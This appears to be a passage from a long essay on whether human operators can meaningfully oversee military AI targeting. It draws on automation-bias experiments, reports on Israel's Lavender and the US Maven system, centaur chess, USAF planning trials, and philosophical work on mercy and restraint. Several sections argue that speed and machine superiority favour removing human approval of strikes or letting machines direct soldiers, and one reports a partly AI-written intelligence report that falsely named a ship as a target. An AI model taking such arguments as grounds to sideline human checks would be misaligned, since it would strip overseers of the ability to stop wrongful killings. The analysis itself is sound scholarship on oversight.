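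In all the experiments on human judgement, researchers scripted the advice instead of using a working AI model, and in the aircraft and drone tasks they made it wrong about half the time. Both choices probably make people look better at catching errors than operators would be today. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI systems often fail by producing something plausible but false, which is harder to spot than a bare label that contradicts a picture. Real systems are also right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator used to sound recommendations is therefore in a worse position to catch a bad one than a volunteer who has just seen several.

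### Human review of AI-recommended targets

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza, had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. An intelligence officer told them that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The outlets also reported that the army knew about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong.

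The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. They said such systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently, and that the military assesses every strike to limit harm to civilians. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence level its commanders chose to accept.

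The 20-second figure should be treated as an allegation, because it rests on anonymous testimony that officials deny. But the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer would also weaken the human check. If commanders accept a lower level of confidence, more of the names that reach reviewers will be wrong, and reviewers who have only seconds will catch fewer of those errors. A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man will not notice when the machine has picked the wrong man.

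The public figures on the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 count targets attacked. Bloomberg reported in March that US forces attacked 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,000 in ten days, using the Maven Smart System, which fuses intelligence and helps identify targets. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets months before. Asked about AI, US Central Command emphasised that humans made the final targeting decisions, which does not show what they could check before approving a strike.

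Staffing figures give a better idea of the pressure on each person. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that 20 people in an American corps that used Maven before 2026 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the output was the same, each person handled about 100 times as much. Much of the work saved was presumably searching and copying, which machines do well. But some of those 2,000 people would also have noticed things that did not fit, and no one has reported how many errors they caught.

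*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area before they strike) that can attack without human approval in the final stage of flight. Any human check on such an attack has to come before that stage.

People do sometimes catch errors in time. CNN reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that an intelligence report from US Special Operations Command, written partly with AI, had falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for Iran's nuclear programme. Aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when further investigation showed that the claim was wrong. The check worked because somebody went back to the evidence, and they had time to do so because the target was a ship at sea. Nobody yet knows whether a similar check failed before the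 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 170 civilians, most of them children. In March 2026 the authorities were still examining whether AI had played any part in that strike.

### Can training and design restore the check?

Defenders of the centaur model can reply that these failures come from particular arrangements, and that humans might catch the machine's mistakes if they had better training, interfaces and information. Some evidence supports each part of this reply.

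The West Point results are the best evidence for training, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were not a random sample of young people. They were more likely to study science and engineering, and they took the test three years after the public did. The cadets did pay attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. The researchers take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. That might be true in the field if the testing behind the label is sound, but in the experiment the label was worthless because the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other.

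Training can also make things worse. The Patriot operators had trained for years, and had learned to trust the software and concentrate on missiles. They needed practice at disagreeing with the system when it was wrong. Practising the task without the machine may matter just as much, because an operator whose judgement has been shaped by the machine's output is a weak check on it. In non-military experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

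Holbrook and colleagues suggest designing interfaces that make people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or that show the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Their own drone experiments give reason to doubt that deliberating first helps much when people have nothing more to consider. Participants looked at the image for as long as they liked, committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed.

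Bode doubts that a better division of labour can solve the problem. Militaries often start by listing what humans and machines each do best, as Scharre does. She argues that handing a task to a machine also changes the human's role and creates new weaknesses, and that people are known to be poor at staying vigilant over a system that rarely fails. A human added at the end of such a process risks being "ornamental". She also notes that automation bias grows under the pressure and stress typical of war, which neither of the laboratory tasks could reproduce.

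Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that a last-moment override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm, because an operator under extreme time pressure has no more information than the system and less capacity to process it. He proposes that people set the acceptable balance of errors in advance, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is drifting instead of second-guessing single decisions.

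This is sensible for repeated faults, where a few early errors can warn of more, but it helps less when the first error is the disaster. It also requires outside information. To see that a system has started to pick the wrong targets, somebody has to find out what it hit, and that is often hardest during a war. The Patriot losses became obvious quickly because the victims were on the same side as the crews.

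### The condition that fails most often

Of the four conditions for a working fail-safe, independent information is the one most often missing in this evidence. The Patriot crews had formal authority over their weapons, but the aircraft's IFF was silent, their links to other units were weak, and they could consult only the system that was wrong. In the drone experiments, participants had unlimited time and could ignore the robot without personal penalty. They still deferred to it in most cases, because the evidence they needed had vanished from the screen. The cadets, who could check the aircraft for themselves, were much harder to mislead.

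Lack of time comes second, and it often causes the lack of information, since finding a second source takes longer than pressing a button. Lack of authority is the least common problem, at least on paper, since somebody was entitled to say no in nearly every case here. Willingness is harder to judge from outside, because an operator who defers out of habit looks the same as one who has no grounds for objecting. The clearest exception is the Vincennes, whose crew had the right information and a few minutes to use it but still fired.

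## Does the human still help once the machine is better?

A person who misses many of the machine's errors may still be worth having if the two together do better than the machine alone. This performance claim became popular because of evidence from chess.

### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played with a computer instead of against one. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC running a chess program of their choice. Kasparov, who described this "Advanced Chess" in a 2010 essay, found that the program took care of tactics and left the players free to think about strategy. It also cancelled his advantage over Topalov in calculation. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3.

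In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which any mixture of people and computers could enter. Human-computer teams beat even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters, because they were better at making their programs look deeply into a position. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process. According to War on the Rocks, US deputy defence secretary Robert Work used freestyle chess to promote the "third offset strategy", which paired human strategy with computer speed.

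The teams' lead was less clear than the story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study, used a 2013 chess program to grade performances in eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 and a similar number of performances by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that best matched the program's choice of moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

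Any lead that human-machine teams had over chess programs alone did not last. In an interview in chess24 (2017), Kasparov still thought that a good enough operator with several programs could beat the best single program. Scharre had given up this view by 2023, when he said in the U.S. Army War College conversation that chess programs had become so strong that the human adds nothing and "just gets in the way".

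Extra thinking time has not preserved the human's contribution. Correspondence chess players have days to consider a move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he won the 32nd world correspondence championship. In 2017 he had beaten the reigning Russian champion with a prepared move whose strength the programs of the time did not detect at first. In the world final he had only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

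A former highly ranked player disagrees in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, saying that people still find mistakes in published opening books and steer opponents into them, though this takes a great deal of time. Edwards's draws show that very little is left for a human to add, but they do not refute this claim, since two nearly perfect players would draw whether or not a human helped either of them.

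### The shepherd

Kasparov has since replaced the centaur with the shepherd. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he compared people to shepherds who nudge a flock of algorithms and put the right machine on the right task. He would rather have an experienced nurse than a star professor work with a powerful radiology system, because the nurse would know to add only a little. He also gave an example of a useful nudge. He thought AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, overvalued bishops relative to knights. A person who knew this could steer another program towards positions where AlphaZero would lose because of the mistake.

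A military shepherd would choose which system to use, where to use it, and when to withdraw it, but would not check each shot. This is much looser control than the C-RAM operator has.

Even the job of choosing between programs may not stay human. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) points out that in freestyle chess the human's main contribution was already deciding which program to follow when the programs disagreed. Zahavy and colleagues have since built a system that combines up to ten programs with different strategies and switches between them when one gets stuck, and it played better than AlphaZero alone.

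Choosing between programs is easier to automate in chess than in war. Every chess game ends with a result, so a developer can test millions of choices and keep the ones that win. A commander choosing between two targeting systems may never learn which would have done better.

### People and AI in experiments

The pattern could be peculiar to chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive number means the pair did better.

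| Human-AI pair compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
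| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people a good deal, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 effect sizes came from those tasks.

The last two rows matter most for the centaur model, and one of the pooled experiments shows the reason for them. It used the same design for two tasks, classifying pictures of birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. They got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself.

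The two groups used advice of the same quality very differently. By the formula for a pair's error rate, the people judging birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90% accuracy. The people judging reviews must have overruled more than 5% of the AI's correct answers even if they corrected none of its mistakes, and nearly a quarter if they corrected half. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, human oversight gets worse as the machine's advantage over the human grows, even though there are fewer errors left to catch.

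Showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its recommendations are two popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments tested a third remedy, dividing the task between people and AI in advance, which is closer to what Scharre recommends. The human-AI pairs in those experiments gained slightly, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

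The meta-analysis is strong evidence that human review doesn't improve routine decisions when the machine is better at them. It is weaker evidence about rare breakdowns, because its 106 experiments measured average performance on ordinary tasks. Scharre wants a human present in case the machine's performance collapses. An overseer could slightly lower average performance and still prevent a disaster of a kind that these experiments would not include.

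### Trials of AI planning

The US Air Force has compared people and AI in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The task was to produce "courses of action", detailed plans for dealing with a threat or target.

In the second trial, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force rated the programs as accurate as people. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of its plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check the plans.

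The software did better in the third trial, in September 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best system took under a minute and that 97% of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard. The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because it sets the best of several programs against people in general. Air Force training also does not usually cover this kind of scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Still, Scharre expects human planners to cope better than machines with unfamiliar problems.

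These figures compare software with people who plan by hand. Whether a human checker improves the software's plans is a separate question, and it depends on how good the software is. If 70% of the plans are valid, a checker who catches 90% of the bad ones reduces total errors only if he rejects fewer than about 39% of the good ones. That limit falls to about 3% when 97% of the plans are valid.

For planning, though, that test is too strict. When the software offers 300 solutions to a problem, throwing out a good one does little harm because there are others, so a checker can reject any plan he doubts. But he cannot read them all. At one minute each, 6,000 plans would take him 100 hours. In practice he would see only the few that the software ranked highest, so it would have done most of the choosing before he began.

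### The minotaur

Sparrow and Henschke expect this kind of arrangement to end with the machine in charge. They start from the fact that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Computers can already find targets, rank them and plan routes, but robots still have great trouble crossing mud or rubble, clearing a building, or loading a gun. Sparrow and Henschke think that writers on uncrewed weapons have missed this gap because their success stories come from the air, where there are few obstacles.

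They then apply much the same principle as Scharre, that each partner should do what it does best. On land and at sea, the machine would choose targets while people tow, load and repair the weapons. Civilian firms already work this way. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides where to store goods so that workers can collect them as quickly as possible, and the workers could not find anything without a machine's instructions. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that software assigns, while sensors monitor their driving.

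This can happen to soldiers without anyone formally putting a computer in command. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows infantry tactical information, and has asked industry for AI that could detect targets and act as a battlefield assistant. If the assistant is usually right and draws on drone and sensor data that the soldier cannot see, a soldier who ignores its advice puts his comrades at risk. Sparrow and Henschke think such advice will come to have the force of an order.

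This also gives them a moral argument for minotaurs. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary danger, and faster, better targeting would reduce both enemy fire and friendly fire. An army fighting for a just cause also has strong reasons to be as effective as it can. If keeping human judgement in charge would cause more of his soldiers to die, a commander would have to justify that choice to them.

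Some of this is conjecture. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the C-RAM gun is already a minotaur because its operators are unlikely to contradict it, but they give no figures on how often operators refuse a shot. Their case also depends on the setting. Sparrow said in the War College conversation that he expects war in space, and much of war under the sea and in the air, to be left largely to machines, with infantry combat the last to change. Where robots can also do the physical work, the machine has no human bodies to direct.

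### What Scharre and Sparrow make of it

Scharre, replying to Sparrow in that conversation, said that a minotaur force was presumably not what we want, and that societies choose how to use a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition in very different ways. He did not claim that centaurs would outfight minotaurs. He also thought militaries were slow to adopt AI, putting spending on it at about 1% of the US defence budget, and that professional identity slows them further. Decisions about force, he said, are the essence of the military profession, and its members do not want to give them up.

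These are reasons to think that armies might resist becoming minotaurs, but not that armies that resist would fight as well as armies that do not. Scharre acknowledged that a country that refuses an effective method of fighting may cease to exist. His point about slow adoption is also dated, now that the US military has used AI to help select targets on a large scale against Iran.

Paul Scharre still claimed in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* that the most effective military systems would successfully combine human and machine decision-making, according to a review from NDU Press (2023). But in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (War on the Rocks, 2023), he described an AI that beat an experienced fighter pilot 15–0, partly by taking head-on shots that pilots may not attempt in training because of the risk of collision. He concluded that machines can far outperform people in command and control.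 If they can, he needs to explain what the human adds to the combination.

Sparrow is uneasy about his own prediction. He and Henschke consider an objection drawn from Immanuel Kant, that a machine cannot respect the soldiers it sends into danger and so treats them as mere tools. A second objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine that cannot give reasons and respond to them may always hold such power. Sparrow and Henschke find merit in both objections but note that they also apply to human generals, who sacrifice soldiers' lives for larger purposes and do not always explain themselves. They still sense that it would be wrong for a machine to order people to their deaths, but they have no argument that quite captures why.

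They also argue that anyone who thinks machines must not give people orders will find it hard to explain why machines may kill people. The objection to minotaurs would therefore count against autonomous weapons as well.

Sparrow's practical worries are more concrete. Officers who stop making battlefield decisions will lose the skill, so an army could not simply go back to human generals if its machines began to lose. Recruits may not want to enlist as "fodder for the machines". And the reasoning that favours machine command in battle also favours following a machine's advice on when to strike first. Sparrow insists that no country should start a war because a machine advised it, but he gives no reason to expect that a government under threat would show such restraint.

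### When the enemy decides faster

The need for speed could push the human out even if human judgement still improved decisions, because a slightly better decision is useless if it comes after the enemy has fired. Sparrow and Henschke cite Thomas Adams's 2001 argument that as AI shortens the time available to decide, militaries may have little choice but to give decisions to machines.

The pressure to drop the human check also grows as a military automates other steps. If a staff needs 19 minutes to draw up a plan, as people did in the Air Force's trial, and a commander needs two minutes to check it, dropping the check saves less than a tenth of the total time. If software draws up the plan in one minute, the same check, though no worse than before, takes up two of the three minutes, and dropping it makes the whole process three times as fast.

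Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, an article by three members of the US Army War College faculty, accepts much of this. The authors expect tactical units to become minotaurs, and think this may be appropriate. They want humans to keep control at the strategic level, where leaders decide whether to go to war, for what purpose and how to end it. These decisions involve moral questions that data cannot fully measure, and leaders often have more time to make them.

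The two levels may be hard to separate. The same article argues that a squad's actions can have strategic effects in fast wars, and that faster fighting raises the risk of unintended escalation. A head of state might need days to decide whether to go to war, and machines on both sides could start one within hours.

A military can also approve attacks in advance. A commander might authorise a weapon to attack any tank in a given area for the next hour, so nobody needs to approve each shot. This could work well for tanks in an empty desert. But the commander can only consider what he knows when he gives the order, and the fail-safe is there for events that nobody foresaw. He is still responsible for the attack, but no person reviews each shot and might notice a church near the target.

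The argument for removing the human check to save time is strong for defence against missiles, which leave only seconds to respond, and for units already under fire. It is much weaker for planned strikes on fixed targets such as bridges, which will still be there tomorrow. Dropping the check in those cases gains little except the ability to attack more targets per day.

### How far chess resembles war

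The obvious defence of the centaur, that war is not chess, also weakens the case for it from chess. If chess is too unlike war for the human's failure there to matter, then the victories of 2005 were never good evidence for centaur warfighting either.

People most often distinguish war from chess by pointing out that chess players see the whole board, but this is now a weak argument that humans will still help in war. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players hide their cards and bluff, but he noted in 2010 that computers were improving at poker. Scharre said in 2023 that AI had matched or beaten people at poker and at StarCraft 2 and Dota 2, computer games that involve commanding units in battle.

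Chess also has fixed rules, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself. AlphaZero played more than 60 million, by Kasparov's count. Sparrow and Henschke think that machines would already direct military operations better than people if war were only moving units on a screen. The obstacle is that weapons, terrain and local people are hard to simulate accurately enough for practice to carry over to real war. Better simulations would remove this obstacle, though an enemy could still do things that no simulation included.

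A chess game also ends with a result that both players agree on. In war, people have to decide what would count as winning and what it is worth. Kasparov told Communications of the ACM that "machines have instructions; humans have purpose", and he expects machines to dominate closed systems, where somebody has already fixed the goal. A human may therefore still be needed to set the goal even after a machine is better at pursuing it. This leaves open whether goals in war have right answers that a machine could find.

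A chess program always has the correct position of the pieces, whereas in the Patriot and Kosovo cases the system misidentified the target. This is the most important difference between chess and military decisions for the fail-safe role. Chess shows that people no longer help to choose the best move from a correctly described position, but it hardly tests whether they can notice that the description is wrong.

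Scharre points out that AI players make moves whose value people understand only much later in the game. This creates a new difficulty for a human fail-safe, because a good order that the operator doesn't understand could look just like a malfunction. Stopping every strange order would give up much of the machine's advantage, but letting them through would also let through some failures.

### What survives if the performance claim fails

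If machines come to choose targets and plans better than any human-machine pair, as they already do with chess moves, an operator who approves each shot would be hard to defend on results alone. The operator would add delay and some mistaken refusals, and would catch few errors.

The fail-safe role could survive in a narrower form, closer to Kasparov's shepherd and to Santoro's proposal that operators watch for drift in the whole system. An operator could withdraw a system that has gone wrong without being better than the machine at choosing targets, but would need enough military skill to recognise trouble, a skill Sparrow expects officers to lose.

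Sparrow and Henschke note that the same force can be a minotaur at one level and a centaur at another. A gun crew might take every order from a computer while a human commander decides whether the computer gives orders at all. The centaur model's assumption that the human is in charge would then hold for the commander but not for the crew.

The ethical claim would still hold, but its defenders would have to accept the extra deaths that human approval would then cause. They could justify those deaths only if the person's moral judgement added something to the attack that the machine's better aim did not.

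## What moral judgement is the human supposed to supply?

Scharre's main example of what a person adds to an attack is a shot that he and his team did not take.

### The girl with the goats

*Army of None* opens with an episode from the spring of 2004, when Scharre's sniper team was watching for Taliban fighters crossing from Pakistan into Afghanistan. The team climbed a mountain by night and hid behind some rocks, but a farmer saw them at daybreak. Soon a girl of about five or six came up from the village with two goats, walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, often glancing at them, and left. Taliban fighters then arrived, and the team shot at them until they were dead or had fled. The gunfire brought out the whole village, and the soldiers had to radio for extraction.

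Scharre describes a group of soldiers who came across a girl spotting for enemy fighters. He notes that the law of war sets no minimum age for a lawful target. A person's behaviour determines whether they may be attacked, and she was taking part in the fighting. In legal terms, she was a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, whom soldiers may attack while she does so. Back at their safe house, the soldiers discussed what they would do differently next time, and nobody suggested shooting her. They all knew it would have been wrong, though legal. Scharre thinks a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her.

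The facts were less clear at the time than this suggests. The soldiers heard a chirping sound as she circled them and took it for whistling to the goats. They realised only later that it came from a radio. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so shooting her based on what the team knew then might also have been illegal. But this doesn't explain why they were so certain, since presumably none of them would have thought it right to shoot her even if they had seen the radio.

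Sparing her also had consequences for the soldiers, which retellings can omit. In Scharre's account, they had to fight and then abandon their position after letting her go, whereas in Drone Wars UK's *Book review* they simply move to a safer area.

In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre asked how anyone would begin to write, ahead of time, rules that separate what is legal from what is right. For this case it is not very hard. "Do not fire on a young child who is not about to use a weapon" would have protected the girl, and a programmer who had heard the story could add it. An enemy could exploit the rule by sending more children, but whoever sent this girl was presumably already counting on the soldiers' scruples. A rule could therefore have given the right verdict, but the law of war alone would not have, and somebody would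 have had to think of a case like hers beforehand, which the soldiers did not need to do.

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at West Point, uses an everyday example in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) to show how hard it is to make such rules complete. He tells his young son not to hit people, but he means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you". Even that rule doesn't let the boy hit first when he sees a blow coming, and it doesn't limit how hard he may hit back. "Unless it is strictly necessary" would cover every case, but only because the boy would have to judge what is necessary.

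### Four kinds of judgement

The phrase "moral judgement" can cover at least four different things that someone may have to do in an attack.

*Reading a fact* means working out what is there, for example whether a man in a field is holding a rifle or a rake. That question has a right answer even if nobody can see well enough to give it. Scharre can easily imagine weapons that read such facts better than people do.

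*Classifying under the law* means deciding which legal category the facts put a person in, for example whether he is taking part in hostilities. On another patrol in Afghanistan, Scharre lost sight of a young man with a few goats who had been coming closer to his team. He found him about 75 metres away, crouching with his back turned, and tried to see through his rifle scope whether the man was armed. A rifle would have settled little, because Afghans in the area often carried one for protection. The man was talking, perhaps into a radio. Scharre realised that the man was singing, either to the goats or to himself, and left him alone. Scharre had to understand what the man was doing, and a correct list of the objects in view would not have been enough. Surrender raises the same problem. Sparrow has pointed out that recognising a surrender means recognising an intention, and soldiers sometimes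 fake surrender.

*Weighing* means deciding whether the military advantage is worth the expected harm to civilians, for example when a missile launcher is next to a block of flats. Two officers who agree on how many people would probably die can still disagree about whether to fire, which leaves open whether one of them must be mistaken.

*Holding back* means declining to make an attack that is lawful and proportionate. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot because he was taking a bath, smoking a cigarette or holding up his trousers.

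Supporters of the centaur model let machines do most of the interpretation and keep a person there mainly as a fail-safe. The C-RAM operator's two checks are both fail-safes. Once a machine has recognised a tank or a radar, there is usually little left to classify, but Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, found it hard to see how a machine could ever classify human targets. John Canning, a retired US Navy weapons designer, suggested avoiding the problem with weapons precise enough to destroy a fighter's gun and leave him alive.

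The human's core tasks as a moral agent are weighing lives and holding back. In *Army of None*, Scharre sets out an argument that the weighing should be reserved for people because, although a machine could decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable, only a human can weigh what those lives are worth.

This does not by itself put a human in the loop. Scharre describes a weapon for which people decide in advance how many civilian deaths they would accept for each type of target. The weapon would count the civilians nearby and call off the attack if there were too many. People would still do the weighing, though perhaps in an office weeks earlier, without knowing the circumstances on the day of the attack.

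Restraint is even harder to exercise in advance. A commander who sets his weapons to spare bathing soldiers has written a new rule of engagement, perhaps a good one, but nobody has looked at a particular man and decided to let him live.

### Why applying rules is not enough

The idea that good judgement is more than applying rules goes back to Aristotle, who called the ability to judge well in practice *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He thought general principles were not enough to act on, because people act in particular situations that no principle fully describes. A wise person sees which features of a situation matter, and learns to do so through experience. Thomas Aquinas, whose work shaped the just-war tradition, counted military prudence as a distinct kind of practical wisdom. On this view, the soldiers on the mountain didn't need to work out their verdict from a principle, because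 they saw that the girl being a small child mattered more than her legal status.

The rules of just-war theory also require judgement. Walzer allows attacks that foreseeably kill civilians only if the harm is proportionate and the attackers take due care, so someone has to decide what harm is proportionate and how much care is due.

Schieman argues that soldiers need this kind of judgement even to follow the law, before they ask whether it is right. The 1977 protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. How much this protects civilians depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable", which can vary from one community to another. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgency, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles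 that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Under such rules, a soldier who sees an unmarked van stop beside a wounded man has permission to fire, but the van may be doing exactly the work the Conventions were meant to protect.

One could write a further rule for such conflicts, but somebody would then have to judge when it applied. Immanuel Kant argued that no rule can replace the ability to apply rules, because applying each new rule requires that ability again.

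These arguments work well against a machine that follows a fixed list of commands, but less well against one that learns from examples, as people largely do. Whether such a machine could follow the law of war is an open question. Schieman himself concedes that the difficulties may be solvable, since nature has already solved them in human beings.

They also do not show that every human operator exercises practical wisdom. Aristotle thought that it took long experience, which a 20-year-old operator is unlikely to have. The operator may also be tired and have only a few seconds for each target. The 20-second reviews that one officer described for Lavender's targets would leave almost no time for practical wisdom.

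### The power to refrain

Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, gives the human a role that requires less wisdom. What matters is that a human can decline to fire.

Leveringhaus's Argument from Human Agency is that once the human is out of the loop, nobody can revise the decision to kill at the moment it takes effect. When someone programs an autonomous weapon to attack enemy combatants, the programmer decides to kill, but the weapon picks which combatant dies. A soldier with the same orders could look at that person and refuse, as soldiers have often done, but the weapon will carry out its program.

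One objection is that revising the decision has no moral importance if the target is lawful. Combatants have no right not to be attacked by their enemies. Leveringhaus replies that morality involves more than rights. Many soldiers die because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time. Killing them may be permissible, but it is rarely desirable, and pity or mercy can be a good reason to spare them.

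This fits Walzer's bathing soldier better than it fits the girl. Sparing the soldier is an act of mercy, since on the usual view a sniper who shoots him does him no wrong. Sparing the girl was a duty, because a child of five is not responsible for the danger she creates, and killing her would have wronged her whatever the law said. This difference affects what a machine would lack. People can write a duty to spare small children into a rule, as they have done with medical vehicles. Mercy is harder to turn into a rule because nobody is entitled to it, and if every bathing soldier could count on being spared, being spared would have become a right.

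Another objection is that modern weapons have already removed most opportunities for mercy. NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus answers that a pilot must still decide to release the bomb. He also accepts that, by his own argument, many widely accepted weapons are more troubling than people usually think, and that an operator with almost no chance to override a weapon adds little.

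He also concedes that saving enough lives with autonomous weapons could justify giving up the chance of mercy, because nobody owes an enemy combatant mercy. He claims only that something is lost when a machine replaces the human, and that defenders of autonomous weapons have to show that the gain is large enough, though he doesn't say how large it must be.

The size of the loss depends partly on how often people use this freedom. Scharre thinks moments of mercy are rare compared with the engagements in which soldiers fire. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall gave the best-known figure, reporting that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy, which would suggest that holding fire was common. Historians have since doubted that his interviews could support such a number, and a man who does not fire may be frightened rather than merciful. Armies that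 want humans in the loop for their capacity to refrain have also worked hard to train soldiers out of it. The US Army took the problem seriously and replaced its old marksmanship training with human-shaped pop-up targets, and the reported firing rate in Vietnam was 90 to 95%.

Mercy can also do harm. An army colonel told Scharre that a group of his soldiers in Baghdad held their fire when insurgents they heavily outnumbered threw down their weapons and fled. The colonel was furious because the insurgents had not surrendered and would come back to fight. He said an autonomous weapon would have fired. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues similarly that commanders who abstain are not innocent if they accept harm they could have foreseen and avoided.

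One person's refusal to kill does not always save the target. In one of Walzer's examples, a sniper could not bring himself to shoot a bathing soldier, so he handed his rifle to a comrade, who shot the man.

### Revenge, panic and cruelty

A soldier who is free to refuse an order to kill is also free to kill without one. In Afghanistan, the American staff sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians.

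Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons could be more humane than soldiers because they would feel no anger or fear and would not want revenge. They also would not have to protect their own lives, so they could wait longer before firing on someone who might be a civilian. He thinks they only need to do better than the people they replace. Schieman doubts that engineers can easily build such machines, but finds it hard to imagine a better moral reason for using them.

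US military surveys of deployed troops in 2006 and 2007 support Arkin's low opinion of soldiers' conduct. More than a third of junior enlisted soldiers thought torture should be allowed to get important information about insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. About 5% said they had hit or kicked noncombatants unnecessarily. Soldiers' stated attitudes don't measure their conduct, and the 5% may be too low, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct. Scharre notes that the military dropped the questions about ethical behaviour after 2007, so the surveys cannot show whether attitudes or conduct improved.

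Schieman replies that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires of them, and that this understanding is morally important. It makes it possible to correct soldiers, though it is no comfort to their victims. Arkin tells a story, heard third-hand, of a Marine who was about to commit an atrocity until his lieutenant told him, "Marines don't do that." The remark could only work on someone who already knew what it meant to be a Marine.

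Leveringhaus gives three other replies. First, machines will not take over all of a soldier's work, especially where someone has to tell fighters from civilians, so people will still have the same opportunities for wrongdoing there. Second, machines are unlikely to do better than people at the current stage of technology. Third, a fully armed weapon can do far more damage than any single soldier. The first reply is the most persuasive, because much of what the surveys asked about happens face to face, in searches and interrogations, and an autonomous missile would not prevent it. The second was a judgement about the technology of 2022, and better machines could overturn it. The third repeats the fail-safe argument, and it supports keeping someone who can switch the weapon off more than it supports keeping someone who judges each attack.

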